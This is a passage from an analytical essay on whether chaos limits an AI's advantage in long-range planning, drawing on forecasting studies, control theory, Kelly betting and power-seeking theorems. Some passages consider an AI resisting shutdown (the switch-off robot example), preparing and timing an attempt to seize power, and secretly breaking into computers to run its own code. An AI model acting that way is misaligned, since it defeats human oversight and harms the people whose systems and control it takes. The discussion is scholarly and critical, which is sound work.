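A much larger collection is less helpful. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting websites, with horizons from hours to years. Overall, events happened about as often as forecast, so those given a 70 per cent chance happened about 70 per cent of the time. This is good calibration, but it isn't the same as skill. Someone who knows that it rains on 30 per cent of days and forecasts a 30 per cent chance every day is perfectly calibrated but has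 no skill against the baseline.

Older records show how accuracy changes with the horizon, but not how AI's advantage does. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a review in which 38 to 39 per cent of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer-range ones did. The reviewers counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30 per cent of the predicted time. This allowed a twenty-year forecast to be six years out and a two-year forecast only about seven months, and the longer-range forecasts still did worse. However, the paper also checked forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and found them quite accurate overall.

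The nearest thing to a direct test compares specialists with generalists, rather than AI with people. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) examined predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They chose two things that change slowly, which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders run, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

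Better forecasters can thus have a lead over long horizons in one field and none in another, which counts against any single rule about how fast the advantage fades. It is also weak evidence about intelligence, because the specialists knew different things from the generalists and may have been no cleverer. The superforecasters in Sotala's example still had a clear lead at 300 days, but the example has no data for the rest of a ten-year horizon.

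### A trend that forecasters missed

Forecasts of recent AI progress show that skilled people can also fall far short of the best possible accuracy at short horizons. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

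Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, and most other forecasters expected less. AI had solved 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI solved one in 2026.

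At least one forecast was too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in 2025, described extremely fast progress. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed on quantitative measures, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. A forecaster who slowed the scenario down by a quarter would have beaten nearly everyone in Todd's comparison.

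This makes it hard to blame chaos for the superforecasters' errors. AI progress over those 18 months followed a fairly steady trend, and people who trusted the trend did well. Expecting the world to stay much as it is wins most forecasting contests, but it misled people here. Still, we know who was right only in hindsight, and company leaders who always predict rapid progress will be right whenever it happens.

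Alexander notes that the top AI forecasters also underestimated AI, and that as late as the summer of 2026 they and the top human forecasters gave it only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, that year. In September, OpenAI announced that an AI had solved one.

Todd identifies two mistakes that made the forecasts of progress too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd assumed it would fall partway back to its earlier rate. Todd also read the scores on the wrong scale. When improvement is steady, a low score tends to double in equal periods, so a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20, but Todd treated it more like a rise from 10 to 12. Both errors became clear within months, as new results came in. Todd had corrected them by the end of 2025, and later forecasts were more accurate.

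## Acting on feedback instead of long forecasts

Expert pinball players can keep a ball in play for a very long time, although nobody can predict its path for more than about a dozen bounces between the disks. They catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still, and shoot it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. The writer Gwern Branwen used this fact to criticize the pinball essay, in which Heninger claimed that players who can't predict what will happen can't plan a consistently successful strategy. By Branwen's account, experts can play for days without losing a ball, until they get tired. Branwen also argued that Heninger's calculation had nothing to do with scores, and that Heninger could have drawn the same conclusion about skill if the limit had been 120 bounces or 1,200.

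Heninger concedes most of this at the end of the essay, describing how professionals catch the ball and aim for the ramps. In a footnote, Heninger adds that this makes the game boring and guesses that some machines release extra balls to bring the chaos back. Heninger still regards having to avoid the disks as a limit that chaos places on players. Branwen thinks the limit hardly matters, because an agent choosing between a button with wholly unpredictable results and one that always gives the top prize has no reason to study the unpredictable one.

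Branwen is right about pinball, because players care about the score, not the path of the ball. It is less clear how many other activities offer a predictable option like pinball's ramps. Pinball has no opponent trying to keep the ball off the ramps, but a firm's competitors look for ways to upset its safest business, and a weak army may want confusion because an orderly battle would favour its stronger enemy. An agent that can't avoid the unpredictable part has to cope with it as it happens.

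### Correcting errors before they grow

An error in the pinball forecast grows at least fivefold with every bounce. Imagine a machine part that drifts from its proper position at the same rate, and a controller that can push it once per step:

x(t+1) = 5x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

Here x is the distance from the proper position, u is the push, and w is a random disturbance, such as a vibration, with a typical size of 0.01. The part starts in the right place. If nobody pushes it, each disturbance grows fivefold at every later step, and after ten steps the typical error is

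0.01 × √(1 + 5² + 5⁴ + … + 5¹⁸) ≈ 20,000.

A controller that measures x at every step and pushes by u = −5x cancels this growth. Only the newest disturbance remains, so the error stays at about 0.01 however long the machine runs. The controller uses no forecast beyond the next step. We can predict that the part will be within a few hundredths of its proper position at step 1,000, even though we can't predict which way the controller will push, because that depends on vibrations that haven't happened yet.

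The measurements needn't be perfect. If each one is off by about 0.01, the typical error rises only to about 0.05, because the next measurement is taken before the error grows further. In a ten-step forecast, the same measurement error would grow almost ten-million-fold.

Left alone, this machine is as unpredictable as the pinball, but a controller can hold it in place for years without a long forecast. Step 3 of the argument, that long-run success depends on long-run forecasts, is therefore false for this machine.

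### How much the controller has to observe

The controller can work with rough measurements, but there is a minimum. Suppose it knows only that x lies somewhere in an interval of width L. One step later, the interval is five times as wide. A message of R bits can tell the controller which of 2^R equal parts of the interval contains x, and the controller can then push that part back to the centre. The new width is 5L/2^R, plus a little for the latest disturbance. The uncertainty stays bounded only if 2^R is greater than 5, so the controller needs

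R > log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits per step.

Engineers call this the data-rate theorem. In its general form for linear systems, the minimum rate is the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors in every unstable direction, as *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains. No controller, however clever, can stabilize the system at a lower rate. If the growth factors aren't known exactly, the controller may need a higher rate, and *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) derives how the required rate depends on the uncertainty.

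If the disturbances in the example never exceed 0.01 in either direction, the width settles at 0.02 / (1 − 5/2^R):

| Bits per step | Width of the remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 2 | Grows by at least a quarter every step |
| 3 | 0.053 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.020 |

Once a controller is past the threshold, more information soon stops helping. Two agents well above it will do about equally well, even if one observes far more than the other. But an agent just below the threshold fails completely at a task that an agent just above it can keep doing indefinitely. A modest difference in speed or sensing can therefore be decisive when events move so fast that only one side can keep up, but it makes almost no difference when both can.

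The figure of 2.3 is also the system's Lyapunov exponent in doublings per step, so it determines both how hard the system is to predict and how hard it is to control. To forecast ten steps ahead without losing accuracy, a forecaster needs about 23 extra bits of precision in the first measurement, and disturbances during those steps will ruin the forecast anyway. A controller gets the same 23 bits spread over ten measurements, each of which also reflects the latest disturbance.

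Because the requirement is per step, a faster system needs faster feedback. If errors grow fivefold every second, the controller needs 2.3 bits a second, but if they grow fivefold every millisecond, it needs 2,300. Branwen argues that speed, good prediction and strong actions can partly replace one another, and gives the example of the hot gas in a fusion reactor, which is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds. Fairly simple controllers can hold it because they react so quickly. Similarly, a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors with a high-speed camera can see which shape its opponent's hand is starting to form and respond in time, so it doesn't need a theory of the opponent's mind.

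A controller needs less information to keep a system within certain bounds than to make it follow a set path. *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (Kawan, 2020) proves this for an idealised class of chaotic systems. The minimum data rate is at least the system's total instability minus the part that never pushes it out of bounds. A fly's path around a closed room is hard to predict, but nobody needs to watch the fly to keep it inside. Similarly, a company's directors may care only that it stays solvent and keeps growing, which takes much less information than making it follow a plan drawn up twenty years earlier.

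### Small pushes at the right moment

The mathematician John von Neumann thought instability could help a controller. Dubé and Després (2000), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, quote his motto from about 1950: "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control." In lectures in 1985, the physicist Freeman Dyson called this a mistake, arguing that small pushes would only turn one chaotic motion into another. According to Dubé and Després, most scientists would have agreed with Dyson until 1990, when Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method for the kind of control von Neumann had hoped for.

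The method relies on regular cycles hidden within the chaos. A chaotic system typically contains a practically endless supply of them, but they are unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point, so the system never stays on one for long. It does keep wandering close to each of them. The controller proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a cycle, and learn from observation how the system behaves near it and how it responds to a small change in something adjustable, such as a voltage.
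2. Wait until the system happens to come close to the cycle.
3. Make the small change that will put the system's next state on the cycle, or on a path that leads back to it.
4. Measure again and repeat. The changes soon become tiny.

Very small adjustments can hold a chaotic system steady, as a standard toy model of an insect population shows. If x is this year's population as a share of the most the habitat could hold, next year's is r·x·(1 − x), where r is a growth rate. With r = 3.9, the population fluctuates chaotically. It could in principle stay at 0.7436 for ever, but any small deviation from that level almost doubles each year and changes sign, because a crowded year leads to a poor one. If the population reaches 0.7486, which is 0.005 too high, it will be almost 0.01 too low the next year if left alone. If a keeper instead raises r by just over 1 per cent for that year, to 3.95,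 the population comes out at 0.7434, very close to the target. The keeper may have to wait a hundred years or so for the population to come within 0.005 of that level, but can then hold it there with changes to r much smaller than 1 per cent.

*Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists physical systems in which the method has worked, including a laser, an electrical circuit, a loop of heated fluid, a magnetic ribbon and an oscillating chemical reaction. Experimenters could measure and adjust all of these in the laboratory, and needed to follow only a few quantities in each. Nobody has steered a hurricane this way. The method also only holds a system on a cycle that already exists. Sending a chaotic system to a chosen state is harder. Researchers call this "targeting", and *Targetability of chaotic sets with small parameter perturbations* (2010) notes that few of the many papers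 about it examine which systems allow it. Dyson may therefore still be right about many of the most important chaotic systems, although he was wrong about chaotic systems in general.

### The spacecraft that went to a comet

Engineers used instability to steer a spacecraft years before the 1990 paper. NASA launched the satellite ISEE-3 in August 1978 to study the solar wind. It spent four years near a point between the Earth and the Sun where a spacecraft can keep pace with the Earth. The balance there is unstable, so a small change in speed can eventually put a spacecraft on a very different path. In 1982, flight controllers began moving ISEE-3 towards the comet Giacobini-Zinner.

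The transfer started on 10 June with the first of 15 small engine burns, according to daviddarling.info's *ICE (International Cometary Explorer)*. Five passes by the Moon then changed the spacecraft's orbit, as Brandt describes in *The International Cometary Explorer (ICE) Mission to Comets Giacobini-Zinner and Halley*. On the last, in December 1983, it flew only 120 kilometres above the surface, and the Moon's gravity sent it out of the Earth–Moon system. A slight change of course before such a pass changes how close the spacecraft comes to the Moon, which greatly changes where it goes next. HyperPhysics' *Comet Giacobini-Zinner* reports 37 engine manoeuvres in all. In September 1985, ISEE-3 became the first spacecraft to fly past a comet.

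*Using chaos to guide a spacecraft to the Moon* (2000) credits this success to sensitive dependence on initial conditions, which let small corrections have large effects. The controllers also had fuel in reserve for correcting mistakes, according to Brandt, who worked at NASA. ISEE-3 had carried 94 kilograms of propellant in case the launch went badly, but the launch went well and a good deal was left over. Some retellings say instead that the controllers had hardly any fuel left.

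Steering by instability has drawbacks. In *From chaos, a new order*, Foust compares it to riding a scooter, which uses much less fuel than a sports car but takes longer to arrive. Mission planners must also model small influences that they could otherwise ignore, such as the solar wind, because the spacecraft's path magnifies them too. The method requires less foresight, but it still needs accurate forecasts from one correction to the next.

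The same mission's controllers could plan 28 years ahead for an orbit around the Sun, but had to correct the spacecraft's path repeatedly near the Earth and the Moon. *The 2014 Earth return of the ISEE-3/ICE spacecraft* (2015) reports that manoeuvres in 1986 aimed the spacecraft at a pass by the Moon on 10 August 2014, and it did return to the Earth's neighbourhood that year.

### Forecasts for plans that can change

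A company can't cancel every error at once as the machine's controller did, because changing course costs money. A bakery that doubles its output has to buy ovens and train staff, which costs more when rushed, so an early warning would be valuable. In *Prediction*, the economists Millner and Heyen (2018) compared the value of such a warning with that of a good forecast of the near future.

In their model, a decision-maker chooses a number X in every period, such as the bakery's output. The ideal choice θ changes unpredictably. Each period's loss is

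½(X − θ)² + ½α(X − previous X)²,

where α measures how costly it is to adjust. Because the cost depends on the square of the change, one big adjustment costs twice as much as two adjustments of half the size. The decision-maker counts losses in the next period slightly less than losses now, by a factor β. Every period brings new forecasts of θ for all later periods.

The best policy is a weighted average of the previous X and the current forecasts:

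new X = a · (previous X) + b₀ · (forecast for now) + b₁ · (forecast 1 step ahead) + …

with weights bₜ = (a/α) · (aβ)ᵗ, where

a = [1 + α(1 + β) − √((1 + α(1 + β))² − 4α²β)] / (2αβ).

The weight on a forecast t steps ahead is therefore proportional to (aβ)ᵗ. With β = 0.95, each further step multiplies the weight by about 0.37 when α = 1, and by about 0.55 when α = 3. An α of 3 is already a high cost, at which the decision-maker follows less than a tenth of the variation in θ.

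| Steps ahead | Weight relative to the forecast for now, α = 1 | Weight relative to the forecast for now, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.002 |

These weights measure how much each forecast affects the decision, but not how much improving it would help. To measure that, Millner and Heyen gave the decision-maker a hypothetical, limited amount of accuracy to divide among the horizons. The best division put most of it on forecasts one to four steps ahead. Very little went to horizons beyond ten steps, even when adjustment was extremely costly and the distant future was much more uncertain than the near future.

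Distant forecasts often looked more valuable than near ones when each forecast was valued as though the others didn't exist, because they reduced a greater uncertainty and gave more time to adjust. This advantage mostly disappeared once later forecasts were taken into account. An event ten steps away today will be one step away nine steps from now, and a good short-range forecast will then correct whatever the long-range one got wrong.

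Barak and Edelman expect better forecasters to keep a lead at short and medium horizons and lose it at long ones. If most of the value of forecasting lies at short and medium horizons, better forecasters can keep making better decisions for decades without forecasting decades ahead. This would weaken the argument against AI's long-range advantage.

How far ahead the result applies depends on the length of a step, the time between one set of forecasts and the next. Four steps are four days for a shipping company that updates its weather forecasts daily, but four years for a ministry that revises its plans annually. Political forecasts may already be poor at some of the horizons where the ministry would find them valuable.

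The model also assumes that the decision-maker's actions don't affect θ. Millner and Heyen say that it suits individuals and firms better than large organisations whose actions change the world they are trying to predict. It fits a town adapting to a warmer climate, but not the world's countries jointly deciding how much to emit. It wouldn't fit an AI competing with governments either, because the governments would react to what the AI did. Feedback might still work well for the AI, since it could observe those reactions too, but the model doesn't prove this.

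### Planning a few steps, again and again

Many tasks require some planning, because a good first move depends on the moves that will follow. In replanning, an agent plans a few steps ahead, takes the first step, observes the result and uses it to plan again. Stockfish does this in chess, and engineers use the same method to control robots, chemical plants and power grids.

*How long is long enough?* (Prat, Lusby and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact test of how far ahead to plan when operating a battery or other store that buys electricity at low prices and sells it at high ones. The operator of such a store has no final date to plan for. Suppose the operator decides on one day's trading at a time but looks several days ahead. The test is to work out the best plan for that period twice, once with the store ending as empty as possible and once with it ending as full as possible. If both plans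 can leave the same amount of energy in the store after the first day, no price after the period, however extreme, can change what the operator should do on the first day.

A home battery that fills every night and empties every evening needs only a very short lookahead. Next month's prices don't matter to today's decision, because the battery will have emptied many times by then. It can trade as well as possible for fifteen years using a series of short plans. An energy store that fills in summer and empties in winter may need to look months ahead. The required lookahead thus depends on how long today's decision affects what is possible later, not on how long the operation is meant to last.

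Prat and colleagues also prove that for some price patterns no lookahead is long enough, though they can put an upper bound on how much the operator loses by using a short one. Their theorem assumes that the price forecasts within the lookahead are correct. An agent whose picture of the world is inaccurate has another reason to plan less far ahead.

Jiang and colleagues proved this in 2015 for agents that learn by trial and error, and Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, restate the result. An agent has estimated from limited data how its actions change the world. People will judge its results over a long horizon J, but it may plan over a shorter horizon H. If each step can earn a reward of at most 1, the reward it loses through imperfect planning is, with high probability, at most

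(J − H) + 2H(H − 1)ε,

where ε measures the error in its model and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. The first part is the cost of ignoring what happens after H. The second is the cost of trusting a faulty model, and it grows roughly with the square of H, because errors accumulate along an imagined path.

If we ignore a weaker dependence of ε on H, this bound is smallest at

H = ½ + 1/(4ε).

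With ε = 0.01, the best planning horizon is about 25 steps, even if people will judge the agent over 100. Four times as much data halves ε and lengthens the best horizon to about 50. The bound is a worst-case guarantee and can be very loose, so these numbers only illustrate the trade-off. But Khetarpal and colleagues found the same pattern in a small simulated world with ten states and two actions. With more data, the agent did best with longer plans and lost less. Useful knowledge from similar tasks had the same effect.

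Short plans make sense when an agent can't predict much of what will happen. An AI with a better model of the world could therefore make good use of longer plans than people can, at least up to the point where chaos makes the model's forecasts useless.

### What learned models can do in 2026

Many AI systems now learn a "world model", a neural network that predicts what will follow each action, so that they can simulate actions before taking them. Two papers from 2026 measured how well this kind of planning works as systems plan further ahead.

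Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tested a system called LeWorldModel on the very simple task of moving a dot between two rooms joined by a door. The developers' released model reached the goal in 84 per cent of trials when it lay 25 video frames ahead, but in only 14 per cent when it lay 100 frames ahead, even though the model was then allowed three times as many steps. Singh's own version scored 94 per cent on the near goals and 26 per cent on the far ones.

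This task isn't chaotic or random. The models failed at long range because of their own faults, so their failures don't show how far ahead a better planner could plan. More accurate prediction didn't solve the problem either. Singh compared three versions whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. The more accurate versions did better on near goals, but the least accurate one did by far the best on distant goals, reaching up to 80 per cent of them. The other two ended up farther from the distant goals than if they had moved at random. These results come from one random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) and one toy task, so the ranking might change in a larger test.

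*HaM-World* (2026) describes a system that controls simulated robots. Its designers explain that a world model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, and that after enough steps different imagined futures can become indistinguishable. They gave their model a structure borrowed from the physics of energy, which reduces this problem. Over the three to seven steps that matter for its planning, its error was 45 per cent of that of TD-MPC2, a strong earlier system. Its average score during training, across six tasks, was about 10 per cent higher than TD-MPC2's.

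A plan of a few steps can succeed at a long task because the system judges it by the reward within those steps plus an estimate of how promising the final imagined position is. Chess players do the same when they stop calculating and judge that being a rook ahead is good, without knowing how the game will end. Long-run considerations therefore enter a short plan as a general judgement instead of a detailed forecast. The system learns this judgement from many attempts at the same task, but nobody has had many attempts at running the same country for thirty years.

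### Where feedback fails

Anyone who has used a shower with a long pipe knows what delay does to feedback. By the time the water turns hot, the person has already turned the tap too far. In the machine example, suppose that the controller's measurements arrive late. It knows which pushes it has made since, but not which disturbances have occurred, and these keep growing until it hears of them. Each step of delay makes the typical error about five times larger:

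| Delay in steps | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 32 |

When an action takes time to have an effect, the controller still needs a forecast, because the action has to suit what the system will be doing by then. A shipyard that needs five years to build a ship has to forecast demand five years ahead, however often its managers revise their plans.

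Feedback also fails when the controller is too weak. A government, for example, may see a financial panic clearly and still lack the money to stop it. If the machine's controller can push by at most 1, it loses the part for good once x exceeds 0.25, because x grows fivefold each step and even the strongest push can no longer shrink it (at the threshold, 5 × 0.25 − 1 = 0.25). Adding a delay of two steps makes the typical error 0.26, so this controller would fail almost immediately, although it could cope with either the delay or the limited push alone.

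Some choices can't be corrected once they are made. AEA's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), an article about Millner and Heyen's work, gives the example of farmers, who choose their crops at the start of the season and can't change them if the weather turns out badly, so they need a forecast for the whole season. An AI that openly tried to seize power might face a similar choice, since a failed attempt would show people what it wanted. It could use feedback to prepare for years, but it would eventually have to predict whether the attempt would work. If the attempt were quick, that forecast might need to reach only a few weeks ahead.

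Feedback is hardest to use when the evidence comes late or is unclear. A school reform may take fifteen years to show its full effect, and by then the economy, the teachers and the children will all have changed. A yes-or-no sign that is right 60 per cent of the time carries only about 0.03 bits of information, so by the data-rate theorem the machine's controller would need about 80 independent signs of this quality at every step. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that, over many kinds of noisy link, even a sufficient average rate leaves rare but very large errors much more likely than a bell curve would suggest.

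Barak and Edelman's case is strongest for strategies whose steps show no measurable progress for years. To use feedback over decades, an agent has to find something it can measure much sooner that tends to correlate with eventual success, as being a rook ahead does in chess.

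## Gathering resources and choosing plans that suit many futures

Money, computing power and allies, like an extra rook in chess, help in nearly every situation that could follow. An agent can collect them gradually, forecasting no further than its next decision, and still be far ahead after many years.

### A small edge, repeated

Imagine two people who bet on yes-or-no events at even odds, so that a winning bet gains as much as the bettor staked. One picks the right side 55 per cent of the time and the other 52 per cent, and neither knows anything about any event beyond the next one. Both follow a rule that John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published in 1956 for making money grow as fast as possible over many bets. At even odds, someone who wins with probability p should stake a share

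f = 2p − 1

of whatever money they have at the time. That is 10 per cent for the better forecaster and 4 per cent for the other. A win multiplies the bettor's money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the logarithm of the money grows with each bet by an average of

g = p · ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − f).

The growth rate per bet, g, is 0.0050 for the better forecaster and 0.0008 for the other. After N bets, the typical bettor has e^(gN) times the starting sum.

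| Bets | Typical growth at 55% | Typical growth at 52% | Chance that the better forecaster is richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05-fold | 1.01-fold | 53% |
| 100 | 1.65-fold | 1.08-fold | 65% |
| 1,000 | 150-fold | 2.2-fold | 89% |

"Typical" here means the median. The average is much higher because a few very lucky bettors pull it up. About 6 per cent of the better forecasters would have less money after a thousand bets than they started with.

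Barak and Edelman's Claim 1 holds in this example, since neither bettor can predict anything about the thousandth event at the start. The better forecaster stays three percentage points more accurate throughout, but their lead in wealth grows from 4 per cent after ten bets to 67-fold after a thousand, because each bettor reinvests earlier winnings. One side's lead can therefore keep growing beyond the period that anyone can forecast.

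The example favours the better forecaster in several ways. It assumes that the bets are independent. If they came in groups of ten that all depended on the same event, a thousand bets would be equivalent to only a hundred independent ones. If the forecaster staked 10 per cent on each group as a whole, their money would typically grow 1.65-fold. Someone who staked 10 per cent on each of the ten bets would lose everything the first time a group failed. A firm whose products all depend on one technology runs this kind of risk.

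The example also puts no limit on the size of a bet. If nobody would accept a stake above £100, the better forecaster would eventually earn an average of £10 a bet and the other £4. Both fortunes would then grow by steady amounts instead of multiplying, and the better forecaster's would settle at about 2.5 times the other's.

Finally, the better forecaster's gains depend on someone continuing to offer even odds. If a ticket with a 55 per cent chance of paying £1 starts at 50 pence, and equally skilled rivals buy such tickets until the price reaches 52.5 pence, the forecaster's money grows only 3.5-fold over a thousand bets. At 55 pence it stops growing. Forecasters can also lose money by overestimating their own skill. One who was right 52 per cent of the time but believed the figure was 55, and so staked 10 per cent of their money on each bet, would typically lose almost two-thirds of it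 over a thousand bets at even odds.

How fast a lead grows depends on the number of bets rather than the number of years. A trading firm may make a thousand bets in a morning. A government that made only twenty comparable decisions in a decade would typically finish 9 per cent ahead of a rival with the smaller edge, too small a lead to dominate. An AI could increase its lead by finding more occasions to use its edge. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay suggested that an AI with no advantage in long plans would make short ones, such as breaking into as many computers as possible and secretly running its own code on them.

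### Systems with and without limits

Vanessa Kosoy's objection to Barak and Edelman helps to explain why chaos doesn't cancel a lead of this kind. As Kosoy describes it, the core observation of chaos theory is that in many systems, the probabilities of later states converge to the same fixed distribution, whatever range of starting states we consider. Once they have converged, measurements of the starting state no longer help, and the best forecast is the fixed distribution itself. This is step 2 of the argument in mathematical form. But the result is about compact systems, which roughly means systems whose states can't spread out for ever.

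Suppose two walkers each step forwards, step back or stand still at random every minute, and one starts ten paces ahead. On a small circular track, each walker is equally likely to be anywhere after a few days, so the head start no longer helps us predict their positions. On an endless straight road, the walker who started ahead is still ten paces ahead on average after a year, though random steps will probably hide this lead. If one walker also tends to drift forwards, the expected lead grows in proportion to time, while the random spread grows only with its square root. After four times as long, the lead is four times as large but the spread is only twice as large, so it becomes easier to predict who is in front. The bettors' situation is like the road with drift, which is why the last column of the table rises.

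Kosoy argues that physics must eventually limit wealth and technology, but that people are nowhere near those limits, and economic growth has continued for a long time without settling into a fixed distribution. This leaves ample room for an AI to plan better than people over long periods. *Dynamical Systems (Including Chaos)* supports the mathematical part of this argument, describing the interesting feature of chaos as sensitivity to the starting state combined with some limit on how far states can spread. Without that limit, a difference can grow exponentially and still be predictable. For example, if two savings accounts earn the same interest and one starts with a pound more, the gap between them grows exponentially, but anyone can forecast both balances.

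Barak replies that a simple rule captures growth about as well as anything can. This is a good answer for forecasting growth, but a weaker one for achieving it. The rule for compound interest is well known, yet someone who earns 6 per cent a year will have about 60 per cent more after fifty years than someone who starts with the same sum and earns 5 per cent.

Kosoy's reasoning also has a gap. Contests are often over a share of something, such as a market or the world's computing power, and a share can't exceed 100 per cent. Shares may well behave like the circular track, with today's leader no more likely than anyone else to lead in a century. But if some positions are impossible to leave, the starting state can matter for ever, even in a system with limits. For example, a firm that goes bankrupt doesn't drift back into the market, and a government that loses a war may never return.

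Kosoy also suggested planning for the long run by starting with the slowest process and working down to the fastest. Some processes take minutes and others take centuries, and the fast ones tend to settle into a balance that then acts on the slower ones. Suppose a country wants a new port. The river's silt builds up over a century, so the planners first choose a site that will stay deep. Trade changes over a decade or so, so they decide how many quays to build once they know the site. They can design the sea wall using average weather, without predicting a particular storm in 2080, and leave the daily weather to the harbour master.

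This works as long as the fast processes affect the slow ones only through their averages. It fails in turbulent air, where errors about small eddies spread to large ones. A single assassination or a virus in one market can also change politics for a generation. Kosoy had begun to formalize the idea elsewhere, and considered Barak's appeal to theorems about noise suspect until someone made it more rigorous. Neither of them showed how much of human history meets the condition about averages.

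### Why most goals call for the same things

An agent that can't foresee its distant circumstances may still be able to foresee that it will want resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They define the power of a situation s as the average, over many possible goals, of how well an agent could do from there:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · average of [V(s) − R(s)].

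R(s) is the reward for being in the current situation, and V(s) is the largest total reward an agent could collect from now on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current situation, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

In a simple example, a robot can either let its owners switch it off for good or stay on and then settle permanently in the workshop or the garden. We know nothing about its goal, so we give each of the three endings a random score between 0 and 1.

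| First choice | Endings within reach | Power | Share of goals for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept being switched off | Off | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Carry on | Workshop, garden | 2/3 | 2/3 |

One random score averages 1/2, while the better of two averages 2/3. The three endings are equally likely to be the robot's favourite, and two of them require it to carry on. Carrying on is therefore better on average, even if the robot doesn't yet know whether it will prefer the workshop or the garden.

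Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that the futures open after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after another. If we shuffle any set of rewards among the possible states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour the first action as favour the second. For an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future, most shuffles make it best to avoid shutdown, since an agent that is off can't reach any other state. Most ways of scoring the video game Pac-Man would likewise make it best to keep the character alive, even if they were unrelated to the real score.

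The theorems concern agents that choose perfectly in small worlds they can fully observe, and the authors acknowledge that real trained systems seldom choose perfectly or observe everything. They also give a case in which seeking power is a detour for most goals. They only conjecture that capable agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

Extra options also bring diminishing returns. With n endings to choose from, the robot's power is n/(n + 1), which is 0.91 for ten endings and 0.99 for a hundred. A robot that already had ten would give up very little to get ninety more. So the model is much better at explaining why almost any agent would want *some* freedom of action than why one would want all of it.

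In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over final outcomes. This definition doesn't depend on rewards at each step. If one position allows everything another does and also lets the agent shift the odds a little further in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others would choose it, and would even run a small risk to get it. Extra money or energy often has roughly this effect. Staying alive and learning more also widen the range, because an agent can always do nothing or ignore what it has learned.

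But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that in many such cases no general measure of power can rank the options unless we know the agent's goals. Even when one route includes a further choice, agents may be no more likely to take it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can either accept chances of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) for three outcomes or go on to choose between chances of (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Agents who prefer the first outcome to the second accept the immediate offer, those with the opposite preference go on, and the two groups are equally large. Tarsney thinks the theory predicts more about agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, because they would face fewer of these trade-offs.

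Other philosophers doubt that such theorems show much about danger. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but that Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. Power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it, and an agent can pursue power without going so far that humanity permanently loses control. The argument for catastrophe depends on an agent going that far, while the theorems come closest to showing that power is useful.

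Thorstad also shows that the count depends heavily on how we describe the world. If we replace the robot's "off" state with ten harmless daydreams, such as counting sheep, that it can move between but never leave, then ten of the twelve endings lie in what Thorstad calls Dreamland. By the same counting, five goals in six favour going there. Accepting this conclusion would give us an easy way to make robots harmless. But if we reject it because a sensible robot would see that the daydreams are much alike, then counting endings was also a poor reason to expect the robot to resist being switched off.

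Thorstad also objects to drawing conclusions from reassigned goals. He gives helping an old lady across the road a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping the two values describes someone who would rather rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more bad swaps, but makes Thorstad no likelier to commit either crime, because upbringing and moral learning don't assign values at random. Training doesn't assign goals at random either, so the share of possible goals that favour power is weak evidence about the goals an AI will have. An earlier version of the critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), adds that it is odd for the agents in these models to be clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to consider reasons against doing so.

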